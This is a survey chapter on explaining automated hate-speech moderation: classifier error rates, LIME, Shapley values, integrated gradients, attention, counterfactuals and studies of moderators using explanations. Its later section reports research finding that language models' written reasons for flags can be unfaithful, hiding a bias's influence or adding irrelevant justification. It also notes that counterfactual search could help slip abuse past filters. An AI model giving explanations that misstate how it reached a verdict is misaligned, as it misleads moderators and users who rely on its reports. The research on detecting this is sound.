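Logistic regression found 85.6% of the 27,761 hateful posts, or about 23,763. Its precision was 92.8%, so it must have flagged about 25,607 posts, including about 1,844 of the 20,288 harmless ones, or 9.1%. On a site with a million comments, 990,000 of them permitted, the same rate would produce about 90,000 false alarms. The table gives the same calculation for a single tree and for BERT, which scored almost as well as RoBERTa.

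| | BERT | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 in the study | 92.6% | 89.0% | 87.3% |
| Rule-breaking comments missed, of 10,000 | 759 | 1,440 | 1,310 |
| Permitted comments wrongly flagged, of 990,000 | 98,900 | 90,000 | 165,100 |
| Precision at 1% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| F1 at 1% | 15.6% | 15.8% | 9.5% |

BERT's 3.6-point lead disappears. BERT catches 681 more violations than logistic regression but wrongly flags about 8,900 more permitted comments. At these thresholds, it is the better choice only if a missed violation is more than about 13 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The decision tree was less than two points behind logistic regression in the study, but it wrongly flags 75,000 more comments.

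The trade-off is different in the Stormfront results. At the rates implied by the published scores, the word-based classifier would miss about 9,000 of the 10,000 violations and wrongly flag about 5,000 permitted comments. Gpt-oss-20b would miss about 3,700 violations but wrongly flag about 30,000 permitted comments.

No site would remove comments automatically with this many false alarms. A site would probably see fewer in practice, because many of the harmless posts in these datasets came from keyword searches or extremist forums and resemble abuse more than ordinary comments do. It would also raise the threshold of whichever classifier it used. To compare the two classifiers fairly, it should set both to make the same number of wrongful removals on its own comments, then count the violations each one misses.

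## Explaining a neural classifier after it has decided

A site cannot read the reason for a removal from a neural classifier itself, but a separate program can produce a post-hoc explanation. Many of these programs give each word an attribution, a number that shows how much the word raised or lowered the classifier's score. Newer systems have a language model write reasons in ordinary sentences.

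### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which can explain any classifier because it uses only the comment and the classifier's scores. LIME deletes random words from the comment, has the classifier score each shortened version, and fits a linear model to those scores. Each word's weight in the linear model is its attribution.

Suppose a neural classifier gives comment B a score of 0.70. In this example, LIME deletes only "called" and "vermin", which keeps the arithmetic short. All the scores are invented.

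| Version of comment B | Classifier's score | Closeness to the original | Linear model's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| My neighbour was called vermin on the bus today | 0.70 | 1 | 0.73 |
| My neighbour was vermin on the bus today | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| My neighbour was called on the bus today | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| My neighbour was on the bus today | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

LIME chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

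sum over all versions of closeness × (classifier's score − linear model's score)²

Versions closer to the original comment therefore count for more. The best fit here is

score = 0.17 + 0.68 × vermin − 0.12 × called,

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. According to this explanation, "vermin" raised the score by 0.68 and "called" lowered it by 0.12. A moderator could conclude that the classifier took some account of the reported speech, but not enough.

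The explanation is only approximate because a linear model has to give "called" a single weight. In the classifier, the word lowers the score by 0.20 with "vermin" present and raises it by 0.04 without it. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a linear explanation may not be faithful when a classifier behaves like this, but LIME can measure how well its linear model fits and show users the result.

A real run can delete any of the words, uses many more versions, and limits the linear model to a few words so that people can read it. With 5,000 versions, LIME explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. A 30-word comment has over a billion shortened versions, so LIME tries only a random sample, and two runs can produce different attributions for the same comment. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's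 results.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's rules of thumb with a calculation from game theory. Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In this case the players are words and the winnings are the score. The attribution of a word is

Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [score of S with the word − score of S].

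The sum covers every set S drawn from the comment's other words. |S| is the number of words in S, and n is the number in the whole comment. The formula is equivalent to adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the score changes when the word in question is added.

The four scores in the table are enough to work this out for "vermin" and "called". Without either word, the score is 0.06. Adding "vermin" raises the score by 0.84 if it comes first and by 0.60 if it comes after "called", so its attribution is the average, 0.72. Adding "called" raises the score by 0.04 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.20 if it comes second, so its attribution is −0.08. The total, 0.06 + 0.72 − 0.08, is exactly the classifier's score of 0.70, while LIME's attributions added up to 0.73.

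Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that give each word a number, called its attribution, and add these numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions must sum to the score, and absent words must get zero. If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whichever other words are present, its attribution must not fall.

Calculating exact Shapley values for a 30-word comment would again require over a billion scores, so SHAP, the program that Babaeianjelodar and colleagues used on their boosted trees, estimates them. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to shortened comments as LIME does, but with different closeness weights. Lundberg and Lee derived these weights so that the result would approximate Shapley values.

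Both methods rely on the network's scores for text with words removed. This can leave an odd sentence such as "My neighbour was called on the bus today", and the network's score for text unlike its training data may be weak evidence of how it processed the original.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses the network's internal calculations. A gradient measures how quickly the score changes when one input number changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that the gradient at the actual input alone can be misleading. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as the strength of an insult rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At strength 2 the gradient is zero, so the insult gets no credit even though the score would be 0 without it.

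Their method starts from a neutral baseline, such as a row of zeros in place of each word's vector. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real comment and averages the gradients along the way:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the real input, b is the baseline, F is the classifier's score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the insult example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the insult an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the score. A transformer has hundreds of input numbers for each token, so the software combines their attributions into one figure per word. The calculation takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

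Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a classifier detects two signals, an insult with strength 1 and a mention of a group with strength 3, and its score equals the weaker signal, 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the insult, while Shapley values attribute half to each signal. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these attributions somewhat subjective.

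### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights, which a transformer calculates anyway, show how much information the network takes from each token. They have no plus or minus sign to show whether that token raised or lowered the score. In the earlier worked example, the weights for "vermin" in comment B were 0.56 on "called" and 0.20 on "vermin" itself. A program that explained the decision by highlighting the largest weight would mark "called", which lowered the score.

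In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. They reasoned that if attention explains a result, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the result. Neither prediction held consistently. On long film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention and the effect of deleting it averaged about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one negative review, the network gave a high weight to "waste", but they found another set of weights that favoured "was" and left the score at 0.01, so someone who saw only the second set would draw a different conclusion about the same score.

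Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but not their test with altered attention weights. Jain and Wallace had changed these weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network alone, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to give similar scores with different attention weights, and the alternatives they found were less extreme.

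They then gave the weights to a simpler model that could not use context. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, although the alternative weights did just as well on one of the two medical datasets. They argue that attention can provide an explanation, but not the only possible one.

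That defence does not make attention a good basis for telling someone why a comment was removed. The smaller BERT has 12 sets of attention weights in each of its 12 layers, and someone has to choose which of the 144 sets to show. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites a finding by Serrano and Smith that rankings combining attention weights with gradients predict a word's importance better than attention alone.

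### Surrogate trees

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a black box. LIME's linear model imitates the network on close variations of one comment, while a surrogate tree is meant to imitate it on all comments. To build one, a site runs old comments through the network and trains a decision tree on the network's labels instead of human ones. An auditor might learn from the tree that the network usually flags comments containing both an insult and "you".

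The site also has to check how many of the network's flags the tree reproduces, because overall agreement, like accuracy, is misleading when flags are rare. A tree that tests single words would struggle to imitate a network that uses context, for the same reasons it struggles to classify comments. Ribeiro and colleagues allow trees as well as linear models in LIME. They chose to explain individual results because they considered it an unsolved problem to explain a whole complex model both readably and faithfully.

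### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in wording that would reverse the decision. If the site flags comments that score above 0.5, the counterfactual for comment B might be "My neighbour was called names on the bus today", with a score of 0.20. The comment's author can understand this without knowing about attributions. The EU's highest court has suggested a similar kind of explanation for automated credit decisions.

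Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, define the counterfactual of a text x as the text z that has the lowest

cost(x, z), provided that the classifier gives z a different label from x.

The search can penalize both the number of words changed and the change in meaning. Their program for rewriting toxic text uses attributions to find the influential words and BERT to suggest replacements. It keeps replacing words until the classifier's label changes. In one example it replaced a swear word with "hell" but also unnecessarily changed "you" to "they". Running the search again with attributions for the changes themselves helps avoid such edits.

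The researchers tested the rewritten texts on a second classifier, which accepted between 83% and 95% of them, depending on the dataset. Some of the rewrites it rejected may have exploited quirks of the first classifier without making the text less toxic. Bhan and colleagues warn that people could use the same kind of search to get abuse past a filter. A platform that gives an exact counterfactual with every removal would spare them part of that search.

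### Models trained to select words

Some networks learn to pick out the words that justify a label, which researchers call a rationale. Švec, Pikuliak and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Moderation of Online Discussions via Interpretable Neural Models*, built such a system for a large Slovak news discussion site, using more than 20 million comments. One network selects words, and another has to classify the comment from those words alone. Training tries to minimise

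(classification error)² + λ₁ × number of selected words + λ₂ × number of switches between selected and unselected words.

The second term favours short selections, and the third favours words that stand together. In comment B, "called vermin" and the pair "neighbour" and "vermin" are both two-word selections, but the first involves two switches and the second four. The training needs no human highlights, only the labels moderators had already given the comments. The training was unstable, and the network often ended up selecting every word or none, so the researchers had to restart it.

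The researchers marked words by hand in 100 comments, and nearly 90% of the words the best models selected were among them. The models selected 10–15% of all words, in runs that averaged 2.5 words, compared with 1.5 for a method based on gradients. The researchers expected these selections to save moderators time but had not yet tested this with moderators.

These highlights may not explain why the system flagged a comment, because a separate network does the flagging. That network could flag comment B because of "bus" while the selecting network highlights "vermin". If the site based its decision on the network that receives only the selected words, the highlight would show everything that network used. But the selecting network reads the whole comment first, and nobody can follow why it selected those words.

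Other researchers train networks on words that people have marked. For *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), three people labelled each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them called a post hateful or offensive, two or three people also marked the words that justified the label, on average between five and six per post. The researchers trained networks with an extra penalty for attention weights that differed from these marks. Few other hate speech datasets include marked words, although *X-MuTeST* (2026) has added some in Hindi, Telugu and English.

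People often disagree about which words matter. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) put agreement on the marked words in HateXplain at 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.62 for a dataset of Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians that experts had marked. So an explanation that matches the majority's choice may still seem wrong to a careful reader.

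### Testing faithfulness

Agreement with human marks measures an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people. Faithfulness requires a test on the classifier itself. Mathew and colleagues used two:

comprehensiveness = score for the full text − score without the highlighted words

sufficiency = score for the full text − score for the highlighted words alone

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words lowers the score, and low sufficiency, because those words alone are enough to produce it. If a program highlights "vermin" in comment B, removing the word lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. If the word alone scores 0.85, sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.85, or −0.15. The highlight passes both tests, even though it leaves out "called", which lowered the score.

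The table shows results on HateXplain, including those of a later system from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025). Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues built it by training one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights to match the human marks. The "match" column gives an F1 score that counts a highlight as correct if it overlaps with the human one by more than half.

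| Classifier | Source of highlights | Match with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | attention | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.118 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT trained on human marks (Mathew and colleagues) | attention | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT trained on human marks (Mathew and colleagues) | LIME | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BERT trained on human marks (Eilertsen and colleagues) | attention | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

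The highlights with the highest comprehensiveness matched people's choices worst. Those from Eilertsen and colleagues' system matched best, 2.4 times as well as those from the best earlier system, a recurrent network, but had the lowest comprehensiveness in the table. This may be partly because their system marked fewer words than people did, and partly because the rest of the network can still use other words when only one set of attention weights is trained. Their sufficiency score was the best of the five, so the evidence that the method made explanations more faithful is mixed.

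Word-removal tests also damage the text, so a bad result may come from a faulty explanation, a faulty network, or the network's reaction to unnatural input. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated these causes, so they judged attribution methods by mathematical conditions instead.

### When the explanation changes but the verdict does not

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested whether two nearly identical classifiers would have the same explanations. They trained pairs that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers, using four transformers and four datasets. The datasets contained financial headlines, film reviews and biographies, but no moderation data.

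When both classifiers gave the same answer, the researchers compared the quarter of the words with the highest attributions for each. They divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 65% for Kernel SHAP and 56% for integrated gradients. Two lists of four words that share three have an overlap of 60%. A site that retrained its classifier could therefore remove comment B again but highlight different words.

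They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose final layers had random values. The overlap with this copy was 29% for Kernel SHAP but 50% for integrated gradients, and for two simpler gradient methods it was about as high as between two trained classifiers. These methods' attributions therefore seem to depend only partly on how the classifier learned to choose a label. But the copy kept the trained transformer below its final layers, so some overlap is unsurprising. A text can also contain several words that support the same label, so two different highlights may both be reasonable.

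Kernel SHAP was the best at finding words that affected the result. On long film reviews, BERT's label changed after an average of 10% of the words were removed in the order Kernel SHAP ranked them, compared with 39% for integrated gradients and 58% for a random order. However, the attributions also beat a random order on copies of the classifier with untrained final layers, so passing a word-removal test does not prove that an explanation reflects what the classifier learned from its training labels.

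Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared Shapley values and integrated gradients on moderation data. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 more. The classifier was 94% accurate, with an F1 of 0.62 for toxic comments. They then examined selected comments that it had labelled with high confidence, some correctly and some incorrectly.

Shapley values concentrated on a few explicit words, such as insults. In some false alarms, they highlighted one political or negative word that was harmless in context. Integrated gradients spread the attribution over more words, which captured more context but made the explanation harder to read. For one harmless comment, the words with the highest attributions included "away", "war" and "to".

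Dhara and Sheth did not measure faithfulness, and their detailed examples use different comments for each method, so the study does not show which method is more faithful. Shapley values would give a site's moderators a clearer highlight, but that clarity can make a mistaken flag look well founded.

### Is an approximate explanation good enough?

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations on principle. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, a site could use it as the classifier and discard the original. An explanation simple enough to read must therefore differ from the black box somewhere. If a surrogate tree agrees with a network on 90% of comments, it misrepresents the network's decisions on the other 10%, and an affected user cannot tell whether their comment is one of them. Even when the tree and the network agree, they may have used different features.

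Defenders of approximate explanations argue that they can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts kept out of training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The high accuracy score did not reveal that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

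Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different users. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on headers can remove them and test it again, so it doesn't matter if LIME is sometimes wrong. The person who wrote comment B cares about only one decision and has no access to the classifier. LIME's explanation of that decision may be wrong even if its explanations are usually right.

### Reasons written by language models

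A language model might generate the explanation that comment B "breaks rule 3, which forbids comparing people to animals". It might also generate several paragraphs of reasoning before its label, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. Both are easier to read than a list of attributions, but the model generates them one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how the model produced the label.

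Anyone can check whether rule 3 exists and covers comment B. That shows whether the verdict is justifiable, but not whether the rule led to it. To test that, a site could delete rule 3 from the prompt and run the comment again. If the model still flagged it and cited a different rule, rule 3 was probably not the real reason, unless both rules covered the comment.

Written explanations can contradict the label they accompany or overstate the case for it. *SMARTER* (2025) describes explanations by a Llama model that pointed out offensive content in a post and then labelled the post normal. *Explain the Flag* (2026), a study of a system that explains hate speech flags in several languages, found that explanations of wrongly classified texts tended to add information to justify the result, and that this information was sometimes irrelevant or excessive. The users with the best grounds for an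 appeal may therefore receive some of the most elaborate justifications. Evaluators also reported that explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was.

Reasoning written before the verdict could help determine it. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested this on models that check chatbot prompts and replies, a task close to comment moderation. He trained the same small Llama model with and without written reasoning, and average F1 was almost identical, at 81.35% and 81.42%. When a model rewrote its reasoning from scratch, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. A follow-up, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), tested a model that also handles images. The verdict changed for 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of images, and longer reasoning was no more likely to lead to a correct answer.

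Stable verdicts are weak evidence on their own, because a model whose reasoning produced its verdict would usually reach the same one twice. Na's other experiment provides stronger evidence. He trained a linear probe to read the verdict from the model's internal numbers at the end of its reasoning, then used the probe on numbers from near the beginning. The probe gave the same verdict with almost the same confidence, which suggests that the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote out the reasons.

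*BEAVER* (2025) tested whether two models' answers followed from their reasoning, using prompts that could lead to toxic text. When a model decided in its reasoning to refuse, a risky answer was likely in only 5.8% of cases for one model and 3.0% for the other. On coding prompts, the models planned secure code but were then likely to write insecure code in 22% and 49% of cases. The test used only ten prompts per task, and the models were writing text, not moderating it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier research that also found that the influence of written reasoning on the answer varies considerably between tasks, so a site would have to test its own moderation model.

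A model's answer can follow from its stated reasoning even if both have a cause that the reasoning leaves out. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) reports an argument that existing tests of free-text explanations measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the explanations are faithful.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) describes a more direct test. A second language model changes one fact in the question at a time, and the researchers measure how much each change affects the answer. They then compare the facts that affected the answer with those the explanation implied were important. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the bias's influence on the answer.

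A moderation site could run the same test by changing only the group that a comment mentions. Hy4 Preview, for example, did not treat "I really can't stand women like you" as hate speech, but its verdict changed when the sentence was about trans people. If the explanation for the milder verdict were that the comment was about one person, it would look reasonable by itself. Only comparing the two sentences would show that the verdict depended on the group.

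## What moderators are shown and whether it helps them

When a moderator opens comment B in a review queue, the software may also show its score, highlight "vermin" or name the rule it predicts the comment breaks. Researchers have measured how such additions affect how fast moderators decide, how often they are right, how much they trust the software and how often they follow it when it is wrong. An explanation that improves one of these often leaves the others unchanged or makes them worse.

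### What each display tells a moderator

The table shows six common displays as they might appear beside comment B. For the tree path, we assume that B's author has had a comment removed before.

| Display | Example for comment B | What it tells a moderator | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "vermin" in red | where to look first | whether the comment uses the word or quotes it |
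| Bars of word weights | vermin +0.68, called −0.12 | which words raised or lowered the score | whether the comment breaks a rule |
| Tree path | listed word → earlier removal → remove | every check that led to the result | whether those checks were sensible |
| Confidence score | 70% | how sure the model is | why it is sure, and whether it should be |
| Rule | "Rule 3: comparing people to animals" | what to compare the comment with | whether the rule led to the flag |
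| Similar past cases | "These people are vermin" (removed) | how the site decided earlier | whether the cases are alike in the way that matters |

The path shown for a decision tree is exactly how it reached its decision, and the bars for a linear model show exactly how much each feature contributed to the score. For a neural classifier, the bars are only estimates. A confidence score is often not a true probability.

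Showing similar cases suits moderators who want to decide consistently. *Enabling Informational Autonomy through Explanation of Content Moderation* (2022) presents an interface where people type in a message, see how a neural classifier labels it and compare it with similar messages. However, a search for text similar to comment B could easily find comment A, which shares B's most distinctive word but has the opposite correct label.

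The rule a moderator is shown depends partly on which model the site uses. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each cited only a small part of Bluesky's policy. The two models cited similar rules when they agreed on a label and very different ones when they disagreed. Human annotators who compared the citations in cases of disagreement preferred Gemma's 51% of the time, and their agreement with one another was only modest (kappa of 0.25). A plausible citation therefore does little to help a moderator tell which of two models is right.

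*Design principles for user interfaces in AI-based decision support systems* (Meske and Bunde, 2022) describes a hate speech dashboard developed over three rounds of design with 641 participants. The first version combined highlighted words with a bar chart of word weights, a confidence dial, a word cloud and charts of the comment author's past behaviour. Eleven people with moderating experience tried it. Some found the number of charts overwhelming, and one saw no use for the bar chart beside the highlighting. The researchers removed the bar chart and the word cloud, and replaced the dial with a plain percentage. They also added a record of earlier action against the comment's author, which participants had asked for. That record can help a moderator choose between a warning and a ban, but it is not relevant to whether comment B is hateful.

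Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues, in *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, built a similar dashboard for English and German. It kept the bar chart and added similar texts and a suggested level of severity: intimidation, offence or discrimination, or promotion of violence. Severity matters to moderators because it affects the penalty. The model suggested the right level in only 38% of English tests and 48% of German ones, so a moderator would often have had to correct it.

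### What German moderators asked for

In August and September 2021, twelve moderators from German public administration and public service media tested a moderation dashboard on a simulated discussion about equality between men and women, describing their thoughts as they worked. Its classifier had a macro-F1 of about 65%, so they saw both correct and mistaken flags. All twelve wanted software to suggest comments for removal but wanted to make the final decision themselves.

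Researchers then showed the moderators two mock-ups. One highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's label. The other asked moderators whether they agreed with the label, so that their answers could help train the classifier. Five moderators preferred the highlighting, four preferred the feedback question, and three wanted both or thought that each needed the other.

Supporters of highlighting said that it justified the flag, made them feel more secure and let them decide faster. Several also wanted reasons they could give to people whose comments they removed. The feedback question appealed to moderators who knew more about AI or felt responsible for how well the system worked, including some in leading positions. Others objected that it meant extra work, or that moderators with different standards would give the classifier contradictory feedback. Four of the twelve did not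 realise that the second mock-up included a request for feedback.

Most of the moderators assumed that the software was a word filter, although the researchers had told them that it used AI. One of the better-informed moderators warned that highlighting could encourage this mistake. A moderator who makes this mistake will expect the software to treat "vermin" the same way in every comment, and may not notice the different kinds of error that a neural classifier makes.

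Moderators can also rely on highlights instead of reading the whole comment. One moderator first objected that a comment's meaning depends on its context, but after two minutes admitted being grateful for the highlights. When shown a long comment, the same moderator said that in real life they would simply block it.

### Speed

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations on 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three conditions. In the first, they saw only the post. In the second, they also saw a general description of the rule it was said to break. In the third, they saw a structured explanation that marked phrases in the post and labelled their role. For "immigrants are parasites", it would tag "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

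Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post when shown no explanation. The researchers compared the conditions using a statistical model that accounted for post length and differences between individuals.

| | General rule | Tagged phrases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no clear change | 13 | 13 |
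| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
| Moderators who consistently used the explanation | 2 | 15 |
| Moderators who preferred this version | 2 | 21 |

The saving of 1.34 seconds per comment is 7.4% of the average time. For the 50,000 uncertain comments in the earlier example, it would cut the work from about 252 hours to 233. The general rule made no measurable difference, probably because experienced moderators already knew the policy. Most looked at it only when in doubt, and three ignored it.

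All three moderators who were slower with tagged phrases had seen that condition first. Nearly half the group said the posts differed from those they usually reviewed, so moderators may have spent some of the first condition getting used to them. The order of the conditions varied between moderators, so practice alone is unlikely to have produced the average time saving.

The researchers used tags that people had written for an earlier dataset, because the best model available for the task had an F1 of only 53%. They then added errors: 10% of the posts broke no rule but carried a false explanation, and another 10% broke a rule but carried the wrong reason. In the post "Women like me are scum? Shut up", for example, they deleted the tag showing that "Shut up" rejected the insult. The result therefore shows how much time an explanation system that is right 80% of the time could save moderators,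 and a less accurate one might save none.

Moderators were no more or less accurate with either kind of explanation, even on the posts with planted errors. They said they still had to read the whole post for context. Their usual difficulties were slang, unfamiliar symbols and a lack of cultural knowledge, which tagging phrases does not solve.

### Accuracy

Highlighting could improve accuracy, because a moderator who sees that a classifier flagged comment B for the word "vermin" might notice the mistake at once. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested this idea with 480 crowdworkers. Each read 48 Wikipedia comments and predicted what percentage of other people would call each one toxic, choosing from four bands, such as 50% to 75%. The correct answers came from 108 other crowdworkers.

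The researchers deliberately chose many comments that their neural classifier had got wrong, so it put only 37.5% of the comments in the study in the right band. This gave people many mistakes to catch and meant they could not improve just by copying the classifier. The table shows four of the six groups, each with 80 people.

| | Comment only | With highlights | With prediction | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
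| Accuracy | 54.4% | 51.4% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 43.2% | 43.6% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| Toxic comments missed | 27.6% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| Harmless comments called toxic | 17.9% | 13.3% | 16.0% | 13.9% |
| Seconds per comment | 10.2 | 9.8 | 11.9 | 10.0 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Seeing a prediction made people agree with the classifier more often, whether it was right or wrong, and highlighting did not reduce this effect. The prediction also slowed people down by 1.7 seconds, apparently because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, but adding highlights removed the delay.

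When shown alone, highlights led people to miss more toxic comments but raise fewer false alarms. The classifier highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and people seldom questioned the absence of highlights. A moderator might therefore question the red highlight on "vermin" in comment B but overlook "You belong in a sewer", which has no highlighted word. This shift could help a site whose main concern is wrongful removals, but a site using highlights to find more abuse would find less.

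Two other groups saw simpler highlights, one of only the most important passage and the other of words chosen by a logistic regression that ignored context. Neither group did clearly better or worse than the one with full neural highlights. A site that only wants to mark suspicious words could use a dictionary.

Highlighting insults may help people little because they already look for them. In tests of *HateBuffer* (2025), a tool that alters hate speech to protect moderators' mental health, participants who could see the original offensive expressions often relied on them to decide. Quoted abuse and abuse without offensive words would both mislead a moderator who relies on such expressions.

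Written explanations can point out something that a comment does not state. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers short descriptions of the group a post targeted and the stereotype it implied. For a harmless post, the description instead explained why it was harmless, for example because it used profanity without prejudice. All 454 participants judged the same 30 posts: ten easy cases, ten cases of subtle abuse and ten harmless posts that looked abusive. For each post, they had to choose the correct action from four options, ranging from allowing it to blocking it.

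| | No explanation | Written by GPT-3.5 | Written by experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on subtle abuse | 44.1% | 46.5% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy on harmless posts that look abusive | 56.0% | 53.9% | 63.7% |
| Accuracy on easy posts | 85.4% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy overall | 61.8% | 61.8% | 66.5% |
| Median time per post | 10.6 s | about 15 s | about 15 s |

Expert explanations helped people with both kinds of difficult post but made them take over 40% longer. GPT-3.5's explanations slowed people just as much and left overall accuracy unchanged. Other participants saw only the name of the group the post targeted, usually one or two words. They also took about four seconds longer and were no more accurate overall, so they probably spent the extra time thinking as well as reading.

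The results differ from those of the Snapchat experiment partly because of who took part. Crowdworkers had much to learn from an explanation of a hidden stereotype, while professional moderators already knew the rules and could save time by finding the relevant phrase sooner. Another reason is that Zhang and colleagues chose posts that are easy to misjudge.

### Trust

Explanations increase trust more reliably than they improve decisions. In the last round of their project, Meske and Bunde compared two groups of 180 people with experience of moderating on social media. Both used the same dashboard and classifier, but only one group saw highlighted words. That group reported less mental effort, better information, a better understanding of the system and more trust in it. The largest difference was in mental effort. The classifier was equally accurate for both groups, so the extra trust did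 not come from better advice. The experiment did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

The test of the dashboard by Geleta and colleagues has a similar limit. Forty volunteers, mostly university students, saw suggested labels from one of four sources: a person, AI, AI with human corrections, or AI explained through the dashboard. The researchers recorded how often participants agreed with the labels. On German texts, participants agreed most often with the labels explained through the dashboard, at 76%. On English texts, they agreed most often with AI labels that a person had corrected, also at 76%.

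They read the German result as a sign that explanations improve moderators' decisions. Agreement with the classifier does not show that, because someone who accepts a wrong label also counts as agreeing. The German classifier was right on only 68% of its test texts, so some of the agreement was probably with mistakes. The groups were also very small, and the opposite pattern in English suggests that the result may be largely due to chance.

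People may also find poor explanations as helpful as good ones. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 77% of those who read GPT-3.5's explanations said the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 78% of those who read expert explanations. Only the expert explanations clearly improved decisions. A site that chose an explanation system by asking moderators which they liked could therefore miss a large difference in quality.

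Trust can fall quickly too. One of the German moderators stopped paying attention to the AI after seeing three assessments that seemed wrong. Another lost confidence because of a clumsy sentence on the dashboard, which had nothing to do with the classifier's accuracy. Besides the software's assessment, most moderators considered whether users had reported the comment or what colleagues thought.

### Following wrong advice

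Moderators' accuracy can improve even if explanations don't help them spot mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right on 75% of comments and a moderator working alone is right on 65%. A moderator who accepts every label will reach 75% without catching any of the classifier's errors. Researchers call following advice that should have been rejected "over-reliance". Measuring it requires separate results for right and wrong advice.

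Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, made this comparison with 240 people who judged used-car prices. An AI system combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the final advice. They followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time in either case. Seeing the two disagree did not change people's decisions. Written explanations raised accuracy, but mainly by persuading people to follow the advice more often. A moderation dashboard that showed that two classifiers agreed about comment B could likewise lead moderators to follow its advice more without good reason, especially if both classifiers had learned from the same labels.

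The evidence on explanations by language models is similar. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, both correct and incorrect. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself.

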